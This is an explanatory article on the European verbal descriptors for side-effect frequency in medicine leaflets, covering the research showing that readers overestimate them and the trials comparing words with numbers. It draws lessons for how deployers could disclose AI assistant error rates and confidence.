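# Disclosing AI error rates: what the evidence on medicine leaflet risk labels shows

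## How medicine leaflets label risk, and what an AI error rate is

A package leaflet is the printed sheet in a medicine's box that explains what the medicine is for, how to take it and what side effects it can have. European Union law requires one with every licensed medicine, unless all the same information fits on the packaging. Leaflets usually group side effects by how often they occur and label each group with a word or phrase, such as "common" or "rare". Each label, called a verbal descriptor, stands for a fixed numerical range, called its frequency band. "Common", for instance, means that the side effect occurs in at least 1 in 100 people but fewer than 1 in 10. Readers tend to take these labels to mean far higher risks than their frequency bands.

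Organisations that offer AI assistants, the programs that answer questions in ordinary language, have a similar job. The assistants get some answers wrong, and a wrong answer often looks just like a right one, so users need some idea of how often the assistants are wrong to decide what to check. An organisation could tell them with a word, a number or both, as a drug company does. But somebody first has to decide what the number counts, a problem medicine regulators have worked on for about thirty years.

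### The European frequency bands

The scheme goes back to *Guidelines for Preparing Core Clinical-Safety Information on Drugs* (1995), a report by a working group at the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) whose members represented drug regulators and pharmaceutical companies. In *Adverse Drug Reactions in Summaries of Product Characteristics and Patient Information Leaflets*, Croatia's medicines agency, HALMED, still credits the frequency categories to the group.

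The European Commission adopted the words in its own guidance at the end of the 1990s. Accounts differ on the year, probably because the Commission issued two documents close together. One was a guideline on the readability of leaflets, dated 29 September 1998. The other, from December 1999, covered the summary of product characteristics, the longer document for doctors and pharmacists on which a company bases its leaflet. *Changes in Side Effect Risk Communication in Patient Information Leaflets* (Harris, Dickinson and colleagues, 2015) dates the advice to 1999 and describes it as five bands with a word for each. In revisions in 2006 and 2009, the Commission asked companies to print a number beside the word. Its *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009) gives the example "very common (more than 1 in 10 patients)".

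The bands below come from the September 2009 revision of the European Commission's guideline on the summary of product characteristics. The leaflet wording comes from a draft template that the European Medicines Agency, the EU's medicines regulator, published for comment in 2025.

| Verbal descriptor | Frequency band | People affected per 10,000 | Wording for the leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more | 1,000 or more | may affect more than 1 in 10 people |
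| Common | 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 | 100 to 999 | may affect up to 1 in 10 people |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 | 10 to 99 | may affect up to 1 in 100 people |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to under 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 9 | may affect up to 1 in 1,000 people |
| Very rare | under 1 in 10,000 | fewer than 1 | may affect up to 1 in 10,000 people |
| Not known | none | none | frequency cannot be estimated from the available data |

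The leaflet wording gives only one limit of each frequency band, so a side effect that affects 1.5% of patients and one that affects 9% are both described as "up to 1 in 10". The agency chose this wording because readers in user tests had trouble with two-sided phrases such as "more than 1 in 100 but less than 1 in 10". It also tells companies not to put a key to the frequency words above the list of side effects, because the key misled patients in testing.

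The Commission's guideline includes a specimen text in which about 6% of patients get a headache. A leaflet could report that headache in several ways:

- as a verbal descriptor alone: "Common: headache"
- as a band without the word: "May affect up to 1 in 10 people: headache"
- in the combined format, with word and number together: "Common (may affect up to 1 in 10 people): headache"
- as a percentage: "Headache: 6% of people"
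- as a natural frequency, meaning a count out of a stated group: "Headache: 6 in 100 people"

The percentage and the natural frequency both give the 6% figure, which readers can't work out from "common" or "up to 1 in 10". European leaflets mostly use the combined format, which loses some precision but keeps the list of headings short.

The agency's revision of the template would leave all this in place. The main proposals are to shorten the leaflet, group related information and move the important parts to the front. The template dates from 1996 and had its last major revision in 2011, according to *Update of the QRD template* (Buch, 2025), a presentation from the agency's labelling office. *Update on QRD template revision and 'Key information section' (KIS) survey* (Buch, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the consultation on the new draft, version 11, had drawn about 800 comments from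 40 stakeholders before it closed on 31 August. In June 2026 the European Medicines Agency's *Product-information (QRD) templates* page still listed version 10.4 as the one for companies to follow.

### Where a leaflet's number comes from

The European Commission sets rules for how companies count side effects when assigning them to frequency bands such as "common". Companies should pool placebo-controlled trials (which compare the drug with a dummy pill) where these are large enough. They should use the crude rate, which counts everyone on the drug who had the effect, including people who would have had it anyway. Suppose 60 in 1,000 people on the drug get a headache, and 55 in 1,000 on the dummy pill. The drug accounts for roughly 5 in 1,000, which would be "uncommon", but the leaflet lists headache as "common". The company may also state the placebo rate in the summary for health professionals,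 to put the risk in perspective.

Other rules cover cases where the count could be wrong. The company should normally count "sedation", "somnolence" and "drowsiness" as a single side effect, since splitting them would make each look rarer than the effect patients experience. When two data sources point to different bands, the company uses the higher one, unless a better method has given a clearly more valid estimate. The band cannot be based on reports that doctors and patients send in on their own initiative.

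If a side effect never appeared among the X people in the trials, the company treats 3/X as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the highest true rate that is plausible given the data. The 3 is used because, if the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases among X people is (1 − p) raised to the power X, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/X. In the Commission's example, none of 3,600 people had the effect, so the limit is 3/3,600, or 1 in 1,200, and the company lists the effect as "rare" rather than "very rare".

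The Commission also bars general reassurance. A company may not write that its product is "well tolerated" or that side effects "are normally rare".

The numbers received careful attention, but the words were not based on any test of how readers understood them. Since 2005 companies have had to consult patients about new leaflets, usually by checking whether people can find and understand the information. This checks the leaflet as a whole, so a leaflet could pass even if its readers took "common" to mean half of all patients. Harris and colleagues noted in 2015 that nobody had formally evaluated the recommended expressions, even though most of the leaflets in their sample already used them.

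### How many leaflets use the scheme

That spread was fairly recent. In 2006 the same group surveyed leaflets for the 50 most prescribed medicines in England and Wales and found an inconsistent mix of terms. Only four leaflets gave any number for risk. The group later surveyed leaflets for the 50 most dispensed medicines of 2012 and found some kind of frequency descriptor in 38 of the 50 (76%). The recommended combined format appeared in 33 of the 50 (66%), and the other five of the 38 used different frequency wording.

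All 50 leaflets for the most recently licensed medicines used the combined format, compared with 18 of 25 branded leaflets and 15 of 25 generic ones for much-dispensed medicines. Chance could easily explain the difference between branded and generic leaflets. Companies had updated these leaflets about 14 months earlier on average, so old stock does not explain the shortfall. Harris and colleagues suspect some inertia among manufacturers, and add that reliable frequency data may not exist for some older drugs.

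The 66% is a share of leaflets, not of the packs that patients opened, because the team took one manufacturer's leaflet for each medicine and deliberately spread the generic ones across companies. The figure is also old and comes from Britain. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), a systematic review, still cites it as the uptake figure.

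### What an AI error rate counts

An AI system's error rate is the share of its answers, in a defined set of tasks, that are wrong by a defined standard. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing the tasks and the standard.

An invented test shows how much the standard matters. A tester asks an assistant 1,000 questions about medicine doses. The assistant gets 850 fully right and states a wrong dose in 60. In another 40, it gives the right dose but leaves out a warning any pharmacist would insist on. It declines to answer the other 50.

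| What the tester counts as an error | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong dose | 60 of 1,000 questions | 6% |
| A wrong dose, leaving out declined questions | 60 of 950 answers | 6.3% |
| A wrong dose or a missing warning | 100 of 1,000 questions | 10% |
| Anything short of a fully right answer | 150 of 1,000 questions | 15% |

A refusal is not an answer, so a strict reading of the definition favours the 950. But a user who needed a dose and got no answer may disagree. On the medicine scale, the same assistant's errors would be "common" at 6% and "very common" at 10%. A tester could also lower the headline figure by reporting wrong doses, missing warnings and made-up references as separate small rates, which is the same problem as with drowsiness.

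None of these figures reflects how serious the errors are. A tenfold overdose and a slightly outdated maximum dose each count as one error. Companies partly address this problem in medicine leaflets by listing the most serious side effects first, whatever their frequency, with instructions on what to do, but an error rate alone includes no such list or instructions.

The task matters just as much, because an assistant that rarely fails at questions about doses may fail often at questions about tax or football. A rate's reference class is the set of people or answers it applies to. For a leaflet, this is roughly the people who took the drug at the recommended dose for the recommended time. For an AI system, it is a set of answers to certain kinds of question. Suppose 90% of the questions in a test are easy, with 2% of answers wrong, and 10% are hard, with 40% wrong. The overall error rate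 is 5.8%. Someone who uses the assistant only for hard questions faces an error rate of 40%, so the published 5.8% would mislead them badly even though the tester calculated it correctly. For side effects, Yang and colleagues recommend that regulators favour numbers that keep the denominator and make the reference class explicit, and this advice applies readily to AI error rates too.

A side-effect rate is also the share of people affected, usually over a period such as three months of treatment, whereas an error rate is the share of answers that are wrong, and one person may ask for dozens of answers in a week. If 5% of answers are wrong and the errors fall independently, someone who asks 20 questions has about a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, which sounds much less safe than "1 in 20". Whether a 5% error rate is safe enough depends partly on what the user would have done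 otherwise. The error rate doesn't account for that, just as the crude headache rate doesn't account for headaches among people taking the dummy pill.

### Two ways of telling users

A standing reliability statement is a disclosure about the system as a whole, and it stays the same whatever the user asks. It can be a plain warning, such as "This assistant can make mistakes", or include a figure, such as "In a test of 1,000 questions about medicine doses, 6 in 100 answers gave a wrong dose". The deployer, the organisation that offers the system to users, can write the statement once and post it below the chat window, whether or not it built the underlying model.

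A per-answer confidence indicator is a word, number or symbol that shows how likely a particular answer is to be right. An assistant might show "70% confident" beside its answer about a child's paracetamol dose and "98% confident" beside its next answer.

Medicine leaflets contain only fixed statements about groups of patients. Every box of a medicine carries the same "Common: headache" label, whether or not the patient will get a headache. A per-answer indicator is meant to show how likely a particular AI answer is to be right. It can fail in a way that a leaflet can't, because the number may be unrelated to whether the answer is right.

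Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. If an assistant marks 200 answers "70% confident", about 140 of them should be right. If only 100 are, the assistant is overconfident at that level. Researchers can summarize such gaps in a single number, the calibration error. A well-calibrated indicator is not necessarily useful. An assistant that gets 94% of answers right and prints "94% confident" beside every one is well calibrated over the whole set, but the label doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

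Overreliance means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong, and it is separate from the error rate. If users would have acted on 45 of the 60 wrong doses in the invented test, their overreliance rate is 75%. An alarming enough label could reduce that to zero by making people stop using the assistant, but they would also lose the 850 correct answers.

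## Surveys of what readers take "common" and "rare" to mean

The European frequency words had been in use for about 17 years before anyone tested them on a nationally representative sample. Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2017), in *People's Understanding of Verbal Risk Descriptors in Patient Information Leaflets*, surveyed 1,003 adults in England in spring 2016. Each participant imagined a leaflet for an unnamed drug with a statement such as "nausea is common", then typed how many out of 10,000 people taking the drug would get that side effect. About half answered about mild effects (headache or nausea) and the rest about severe ones (seizure or difficulty breathing).

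The table shows the share of answers that fell inside each word's frequency band and the share that were too high. The remaining answers were too low.

| Verbal descriptor | Right answers, out of 10,000 | Mild: right | Mild: too high | Severe: right | Severe: too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | more than 1,000 | 84.4% | impossible | 71.2% | impossible |
| Common | 101 to 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.2% | 18.7% | 64.8% |
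| Uncommon | 11 to 100 | 32.0% | 54.0% | 32.8% | 42.1% |
| Rare | 2 to 10 | 17.0% | 77.7% | 27.2% | 61.4% |
| Very rare | 0 or 1 | 8.7% | 91.3% | 14.5% | 85.5% |

For mild effects, 81.2% of people took "common" to mean more than 1 in 10, which is the top of its band. People interpreted "uncommon" more accurately, but still only about a third of their answers were right.

The apparent success of "very common" is misleading because its band has no upper limit below 100%, so even an answer of 95 in 100 counts as correct. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people told only that side effects were "very common" put the risk at about 75% on average, when the actual rate was 40 in 100. Answers near that average would still fall inside the European band.

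Webster and colleagues also counted an answer of exactly 1,000 in 10,000 as "common", whereas the Commission's 2009 guideline classes a risk of exactly 1 in 10 as "very common". People like round numbers, so some participants probably gave that answer. Under the Commission's rule, they would count as overestimating "common", so 81.2% is slightly generous.

The sample matched the English population aged 18 to 65 on age, gender, region and working status, but the quotas did not cover education, and 56% of participants had a university degree. The survey company emailed 11,657 members of its panel, and only about 9% of them were in the final sample. The researchers left out people over 65, the age group that takes the most medicine, because they doubted that older members of an internet panel resemble other older people.

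### Two levels instead of five

Webster and colleagues tried 14 phrases other than "common", including "likely", "fair chance", "somewhat unlikely" and "extremely rare", and none solved the problem of people being misled.

The answers fell into two clusters. Most people gave a figure above 1 in 10 for the seven phrases that suggest a high risk, and most put mild effects between 11 and 1,000 in 10,000 for the twelve that suggest a low risk. The exact wording made little difference within a cluster. In the mild group, 83.2% of people put "likely" above 1 in 10, compared with 84.0% for "high chance", 81.2% for "common" and 74.7% for "fair chance".

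Adding "very" to "rare" also made little difference. A "rare" mild effect was put at 1 in 10,000 or less by 5.3% of people, and a "very rare" one by 8.7%, although the Commission's limit for "very rare" is a tenth of its limit for "rare". Webster and colleagues conclude that readers turn every phrase into either "likely" or "not likely", and that leaflets should drop the words and group side effects under numbers alone. The result also suggests that AI deployers may struggle to find a word for a 6% error rate that is both reassuring and accurate.

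The evidence for two clusters is weaker at the high end because the researchers sorted answers into the Commission's bands, and the top band covers nine tenths of the scale. If people took "common" to mean 40% and "very common" to mean 80%, both answers would fall in the same band.

### Whether readers expect the side effect themselves

A person can believe that a side effect is common and still not expect to get it. In a companion paper, *How does the side-effect information in patient information leaflets influence...*, Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2017) report the same participants' answers to separate questions. This time they saw the combined format, such as "common (up to 1 in 10)", and rated how likely they were to get dizziness or kidney failure from a new drug.

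Just over half the participants (51.9%) thought that a "very common" side effect was likely or very likely to happen to them. For a "common" side effect, 45.0% thought so, even though the leaflet wording gave its frequency as at most 1 person in 10. Far fewer expected to get an "uncommon" side effect (8.1%), a "rare" one (5.8%) or a "very rare" one (4.1%).

These answers don't translate into numbers, because "likely" on the answer scale is also a verbal label. Some people may have ticked it while thinking of a risk of 20%. Expectations still matter, because expecting a side effect can help to produce the symptoms even when the drug does not cause them. Researchers call this the nocebo effect, the harmful counterpart of the placebo effect.

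People who had overestimated "common" in the numerical questions were no more likely to expect a common side effect than people who had got it right. Webster and colleagues take this as a sign that the words have little influence on expectations, or that the number beside the word draws attention away from it. But the two sets of questions used different symptoms, and only one set included numbers. Nobody rated their own risk after seeing the words alone, so the survey can't show what effect the words had.

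### Differences between readers

The survey found only a weak link between readers' characteristics and how they interpreted the words. Age, gender, education, ethnicity, health, optimism and beliefs about medicines together explained about 12% of the variation in whether people's reading of "common" was correct, too high or too low, and about 3% for "very rare".

People without qualifications had less than half the odds graduates had of overestimating "common", but they also had lower odds of reading "very common" correctly. People who often needed help with leaflets showed the same pattern, which Webster and colleagues could not explain. Some people may have thought in percentages and typed "60" to mean 60 in 100, which the survey would have recorded as 60 in 10,000. That would fit both results, but only 44 participants had no qualifications, and nobody checked how they arrived at their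 answers.

People without qualifications had nearly five times the odds that graduates had of giving a higher rating to their own chance of a "very rare" side effect. The researchers suspect that people who seldom see numbers like "1 in 10,000" find them hard to interpret. Women rated their chance of "common" and "very common" side effects higher than men did. People who considered themselves sensitive to medicines gave higher ratings for all five words.

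### Results from other studies

The English survey is consistent with many earlier results. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies from 1967 to 2020, which together covered 145 verbal terms. It included only studies in English with people who had no professional health training, and pooled the averages where enough studies had reported suitable figures.

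| Verbal descriptor | Top of the European band | Pooled average | Range of study averages | Range of individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | none | 60% | 39 to 72% | 5 to 100% |
| Common | 10% | 59% | 34 to 71% | 10 to 100% |
| Uncommon | 1% | 18% | 13 to 23% | 0 to 90% |
| Rare | 0.1% | 10% | 7 to 21% | 0 to 80% |

The pooled average for "rare" is 100 times the top of its band, and the average for "common" is about six times the top of its own. One reader's estimate for "rare" can be higher than another reader's estimate for "common".

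The averages for "common" and "very common" are almost the same, which supports the idea of two clusters. However, "likely" averaged 72% and "very likely" 84%, so readers sometimes notice "very". The pooled figure for "very common" also comes from only three studies, whose results differed widely.

In *Patients' understanding of risk associated with medication use*, Berry, Raynor and colleagues (2003) summarised their studies of the public, patients and hospital doctors. All three groups, including the doctors, significantly overestimated the risks the words describe. People who saw the words also rated the risk to their health as higher and said they were less likely to take the medicine. Two other risk scales proposed by experts did about as badly. Berry and colleagues urged the Commission to stop recommending specific words until it had better evidence for them.

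Most patients seem to like being given numbers, although doctors often choose words because they think patients dislike numbers. In 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues found on this preference, between 54% and 95% of people preferred numbers, either alone or with words. Education may also affect the preference. Cheung, Wee and colleagues (2010), in *Risk communication in clinical trials*, asked 240 cancer and arthritis patients in Singapore to choose between a frequency such as "1 in 200", a percentage and a word. Overall, 43% chose the frequency and 25% the word, but patients with no more than primary schooling had no clear favourite. Preferring numbers doesn't prove that people understand them, which the randomised trials test.

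### Why readers overestimate the words

In everyday English, "common" describes something that happens often, and 1 in 10 is not often. Four of the five European terms describe risks below 10%, but a reader who doesn't know this has no reason to think "common" means a risk that low.

Cheung and colleagues ran the task in reverse, which gives a rough test of this explanation. They gave patients five frequencies, from 1 in 5 to 1 in 20,000, and asked which of the five European words best described each. About half chose the Commission's word for 1 in 5 ("very common") and for 1 in 40 ("common"). For 1 in 200, the most popular answer was "common" rather than "uncommon", and for 1 in 4,000 it was "uncommon" rather than "rare". For all five frequencies, the most popular answer was either the Commission's word or the one next to it on the scale.

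So people can use the words roughly as the Commission does once they can see that the scale includes very small risks. But the result probably makes the scheme look better than it is. Just before this task, the patients had read a card that gave side-effect risks as frequencies, percentages and European words together, so some may have remembered the pairings.

Readers' interpretations also depend on how often they think the event happens, called the base rate. *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* reports experiments in which weather forecasters interpreted statements about medical situations and students interpreted forecasts of various events. Their answers looked like an average of the word's usual meaning and the base rate. The effect was strong for words such as "possible" and "usually", and much weaker for words for low probabilities or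 frequencies, such as "rarely". *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* describes another experiment, in which people who had read about the risk of malaria on a trip to Calcutta later remembered a higher probability than people who had read about the risk on a trip to Honolulu.

A reader who sees "headache: common" may judge the risk partly from the fact that most people get headaches anyway. Similarly, if an AI deployer writes that errors are "possible", people who already distrust the assistant will probably infer a higher risk than people who rely on it every day.

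The evidence on severity appears to conflict. Webster and colleagues found lower estimates for severe effects than for mild ones with every phrase they tested. Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), found the opposite. They asked 810 people in France to imagine a family doctor telling them they would "possibly" develop insomnia or deafness, which were about equally frequent there. The probability that best matched "possibly" averaged 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness.

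They attribute the difference to politeness, since doctors sometimes say "possibly" to soften bad news that they are fairly sure of. Sixty percent of participants thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness, compared with 17% for insomnia. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was simply unsure in both cases, the difference disappeared (57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness).

The two results are compatible. Headaches are far more frequent than seizures, so base rates would lower the estimates for severe effects in the English survey, whereas Bonnefon and Villejoubert chose conditions with similar rates. *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (Weber and Hilton, 1990) had already shown that severity and perceived base rate each change how people read such words. Politeness probably matters less in a printed list than in a conversation with a doctor.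 It could matter more for an AI assistant that writes conversationally, but these experiments did not test that.

Webster and colleagues suggest that memory also affects people's estimates. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called availability. Most people can remember a headache more easily than a seizure. The effect of memory is hard to separate from that of base rates, since headaches are easy to remember partly because they happen so often. Neither easily explains why 85.5% of people overestimated "very rare" for severe effects. The gap between everyday English and the official bands probably accounts for most of the overestimation, while the other influences raise or lower the estimates.

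### How much the surveys can show

Most of these studies used imaginary drugs, and people might read more carefully when they have to take the medicine. The few results from real medicines don't suggest that their estimates are much better. In *Association between Risk Communication Format and Perceived Risk of Adverse Events*, a survey on COVID-19 vaccines, US adults who saw only verbal descriptors put the risk of each of three side effects at 40 to 50%. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which 120 patients on statins took "common" to mean 34% on average and "rare" to mean 18%. The 34% is at the bottom of the range Andreadis and colleagues found for "common", but the 18% is near the top of their range for "rare".

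The way researchers ask the question is a more serious problem. One study in the review by Andreadis and colleagues offered 262 breast cancer patients only small risks to choose from, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. For "rare", 58% picked 1 in 10,000, which is within the official band. Nobody could have answered 10%, the pooled average from the other studies, so the reviewers left this study out of their averages.

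Webster and colleagues let people type any number out of 10,000. They acknowledge that open questions like this tend to produce higher estimates than a short list of options, citing *Women's perceptions of breast cancer risk* (Woloshin, 1999), which asked women to estimate the same risk in several ways. But asking for a count of people may have lowered the answers. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (Ebert, Miller and colleagues, 2025) asked users of Scottish avalanche forecasts what "likely" meant. People who gave a number of slopes out of 100 averaged 50, while the average across all question formats was 59. The net effect on the English survey is unclear.

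The denominator also makes the test very strict at the low end. Someone who took "very rare" to mean 5 in 10,000 counted as wrong, as did someone who answered 5,000 in 10,000. Only the larger mistake would matter for most decisions, so the 91.3% who overestimated "very rare" include some people whose answers were close enough for practical purposes.

Averages have a different weakness, because a few very high answers can pull them up. Suppose 90 out of 100 readers take "rare" to mean 2%, and the other 10 take it to mean 80%. The average is 9.8%, close to the pooled figure, although nobody answered near 10%. Something like this may well have happened in the studies, where individual answers for "rare" ran from 0 to 80%. In the English survey, no more than about 16% of people put a "rare" mild effect above 1 in 10.

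The typical reader probably takes "rare" to mean well under 10%, and the hundredfold exaggeration fits the average answer better than most individual answers. Most readers still overestimate the word, since 77.7% of the mild group gave a figure above the top of its band. For "common", the problem doesn't depend on averages, because four in five people in that group put it above 1 in 10.

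## Randomised trials of words, numbers and both together

People overestimate how often a "common" side effect occurs, but they might overestimate just as badly when given a number. To test this, researchers randomly assign people to read leaflets that differ only in whether they give the verbal descriptor or the number it stands for. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is responsible.

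Berry and colleagues reported early comparisons of this kind in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients* (2002). In four studies, more than 750 people estimated the probability of a side effect from words and from numbers. The words led to "gross overestimation".

In the group's early experiments, students and members of the public in Reading filled in a paper questionnaire about an imaginary medicine for a throat or ear infection, according to *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* (Smith, Webster and Rubin, 2020). One experiment compared words with numbers among 112 people, another among 120 people aged 18 to 80, and a third among 360 people who read about common or rare side effects.

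### Patients taking statins

In 2004, a trial in Leeds provided the missing test on patients. Its 120 participants were taking simvastatin or atorvastatin to lower their cholesterol after a heart attack or heart surgery. Each read a written statement about one side effect of their drug. The statement described the risk of constipation as either "common" or 2.5%, and the risk of pancreatitis, a dangerous inflammation of the pancreas, as either "rare" or 0.04%. The patients then estimated how likely the side effect was. Yang and colleagues consider the difference between the word and number groups' estimates large enough to matter clinically.

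| Side effect | True rate | Average estimate from the word | Average estimate from the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation ("common") | 2.5% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis ("rare") | 0.04% | 18.0% | 2.1% |

Patients who read "common" overestimated the risk of constipation almost fourteenfold, and those who read "2.5%" overestimated it about threefold. For pancreatitis, the average estimate was 450 times the true rate among patients given the word and about 50 times among those given the number.

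The fiftyfold error probably makes the numerical label look worse than it was. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 30 patients, and a single patient who answered 60% would have raised the average by 2 percentage points even if the other 29 all gave the right figure. The 18% average for "rare" is harder to explain this way, since nine of the 30 patients would have had to answer 60%.

Patients who read the words also took a more negative view of the medicine, although they were already taking it.

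### Ten trials combined

*Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) pooled ten randomised trials, including the one in Leeds and several by Berry's group. The leaflets in each trial differed only in how they expressed the frequency of side effects. The table shows how much higher the average estimate was with words than with numbers. The last column shows, on a six-point scale, how much more willing people were to take the medicine after reading numbers than after reading words.

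| Verbal descriptor | Extra estimated risk with words, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval | Extra willingness with numbers, in scale points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 31.5 | 19.8 to 43.3 | 1.45 |
| Common | 35.4 | 30.8 to 39.9 | 0.90 |
| Uncommon | 11.2 | 5.7 to 16.7 | no data |
| Rare | 10.1 | 4.6 to 15.6 | 0.39 |

The gap for "very common" varied widely between trials, probably in part because researchers used the phrase for different true rates. The results for "common" were much more consistent.

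People who read numbers were more satisfied with the information, by about half a point on a six-point scale. They also said the information would affect their decision about the medicine less. Büchter and colleagues describe the effects on these scales as small to moderate, but important. The willingness result for "rare" is the weakest, because it comes from a single comparison and its confidence interval only just excludes zero.

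Making people more willing to take a drug was probably an improvement in these trials, because many people who read the words were reacting to a risk several times the real risk. It is not always an improvement, since some patients have good reasons to refuse.

The effect may not extend to every decision. Cheung and colleagues asked their cancer and arthritis patients in Singapore whether they would join a clinical trial. Of those who had read the risks as frequencies, 35% said yes, compared with 33% for percentages and 36% for words. Each group had only about 80 people, so the study could have missed a modest difference, but there was no sign that words made patients less willing to join.

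Reviewers disagree about the quality of the British experiments. Smith and colleagues gave each of the three early comparisons of words with numbers 10 points on a 19-point checklist, a "poor" rating. Their checklist also covers how researchers recruited people and whether they justified the sample size. Büchter and colleagues judged the overall risk of bias to be low, because the trials were simple and people answered immediately. Researchers in the Leeds trial could have known which statement the next patient would get, but leaving that trial out did not change the pooled results.

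The more serious limit is that the evidence is narrow. Two groups of British researchers ran all ten trials, with participants who were easy to recruit. Nine trials used imaginary situations, and none followed up to see what participants did.

### Readers overestimate numbers too

In the trials that reported this, only 9% to 50% of people given a number gave the right figure afterwards. Büchter and colleagues found average overestimates of 2% to 20% with numbers and 3% to 54% with words.

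This is surprising, since the answer was on the page. Büchter and colleagues suggest that some people have trouble with numbers and that others believe their own risk is higher than average. People asked how likely a side effect is may also give a personal judgement instead of repeating the leaflet. That judgement can be reasonable, since a patient who often gets constipation has grounds for expecting more than a 2.5% risk.

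People do not overestimate every stated risk, however. Kube, Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, told volunteers in a German laboratory that a cream made 60% of users itch. On average, the volunteers put their own chance of itching at 51% if told "60%" and 42% if told "6 out of 10". In a separate experiment with a stated risk of 25%, the averages in four groups ranged from 28% to 38%.

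These results would fit a general tendency for people's estimates to shift towards the middle of the scale, so that they overestimate small risks and underestimate large ones. If people treat AI error rates the same way, they will take a stated 6% to be somewhat higher, but their estimates will probably be far lower than if the errors were described as "common".

### Adding a word to the number

Most European leaflets now give the word and the number together, so the results for words alone don't show whether those leaflets mislead people. The number might cancel the word's effect, or the word might still raise people's estimates of the risk.

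The combined format seems better than the word alone. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* describes an experiment by Berry and Hochhauser, who asked 96 people to imagine joining a trial of a new drug for a skin condition. Half read a booklet that described the drug's side effects with the European words alone, and half read one that gave the words with their numbers. Berry and Hochhauser stated the result in the title of their 2006 paper, *Verbal labels can triple perceived risk in clinical trials*.

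Trials that tested the number alone favour leaving out the word. In *Communicating the Risk of Side Effects to Patients*, Knapp, Raynor and colleagues (2009) asked 187 users of a British cancer charity's website to imagine taking the cancer drug tamoxifen. One group read words such as "common", another read figures such as "less than 1 in 10 people", and a third read both.

People who read only figures estimated the chance of two of the four side effects more accurately than people who read only words or both. They also estimated the chance of having any side effect more accurately, and thought the drug less of a risk to health. People who read both expected the information to have more influence on their use of tamoxifen than people who read only figures did. Because the format made no clear difference for the other two side effects, Knapp and colleagues concluded only that the combined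 format was not "unequivocally superior".

Knapp, Gardner and Woolf then tested the added word in a larger trial, using paclitaxel, a chemotherapy drug also sold as Taxol. Its public registration, ISRCTN's *Are people's perceived risks of medicine side effects affected by the words* (2014), lists the four versions that participants could get:

- "May affect more than 1 in 10 people"
- "Very common: may affect more than 1 in 10 people"
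- "Will affect more than 1 in 10 people"
- "Very common: will affect more than 1 in 10 people"

The wording changed with the frequency of each side effect. The researchers tested "will" because it seemed more accurate than the recommended "may". If 1 in 10 people get a side effect, some people will certainly get it. Visitors to the charity's pages about cancer drugs read information on ten side effects of paclitaxel, then estimated how often five of them occurred and how often people had any side effect.

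In a study of 339 people by Yang and colleagues, those who saw the added word gave higher estimates for every side effect they were asked about, and four of the differences were statistically significant. Whether the text said "may" or "will" made no material difference.

The University of York's *Judging the risk of medicine* (2015) quotes Knapp as saying that no evidence supported the recommended format. Knapp also acknowledged that this was a single study of one medicine, with participants recruited online. They had chosen to visit a cancer website, so they may have read more carefully than most people read a leaflet for a headache pill. But both groups saw the same number, so the word is the most likely explanation for the difference.

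Webster and Rubin (2020), in *The effect of positively framing side-effect risk in two different formats*, describe the problem as a conflict within the label. People take "common" to mean more than half, but the figure beside it is "up to 1 in 10". Some readers may settle on a figure in between. If a deployer followed the European scale and wrote "Errors are common (6 in 100 answers)", users would probably expect more errors than if they had read "6 in 100 answers" alone.

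### Percentages, natural frequencies and "up to" bands

*Perceived risk of medicine side effects*, by Knapp, Gardner and colleagues, compared words, percentages and natural frequencies in two experiments, with 148 and 137 users of the charity's website. Words again produced the highest estimates of risk. In Cancer Research UK's *Confusing leaflets put patients off medication* (2009), Knapp recommended "three in 10 people" over "30 per cent" for most readers, because percentages are abstract. Yang and colleagues more cautiously took the results to suggest that natural frequencies can be more accurate for some readers.

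Kube and colleagues found the opposite in an online experiment with 244 people. Participants read about four imaginary medicines, and those who saw a risk written as "1 in 10" rated their own risk higher than those who saw "10%". The same happened at 1% and 0.1%, but not at 0.01%. Since participants mostly overestimated their risk, the percentages brought their estimates closer to the stated figure.

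The answer format may explain part of the disagreement. In the online experiment, people answered on a scale from 0% to 100%, so those who had read "10%" could copy the figure, while those who had read "1 in 10" had to convert it. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for developers of patient decision aids, cites a US survey in which 30% of people could not convert 20 in 100 to a percentage.

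Webster and Rubin instead asked participants for a count out of 10,000, and natural frequencies produced more accurate answers than percentages. But this explanation doesn't fit every result, because Büchter and colleagues say the estimates in the earlier British trials were also percentages.

Neither format is clearly better in general, and Yang and colleagues say that no single format suits every task. For drug benefits, the evidence leans towards natural frequencies. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009), a randomised trial of ways to describe the benefits of statins, concluded that natural frequencies were probably the most suitable format.

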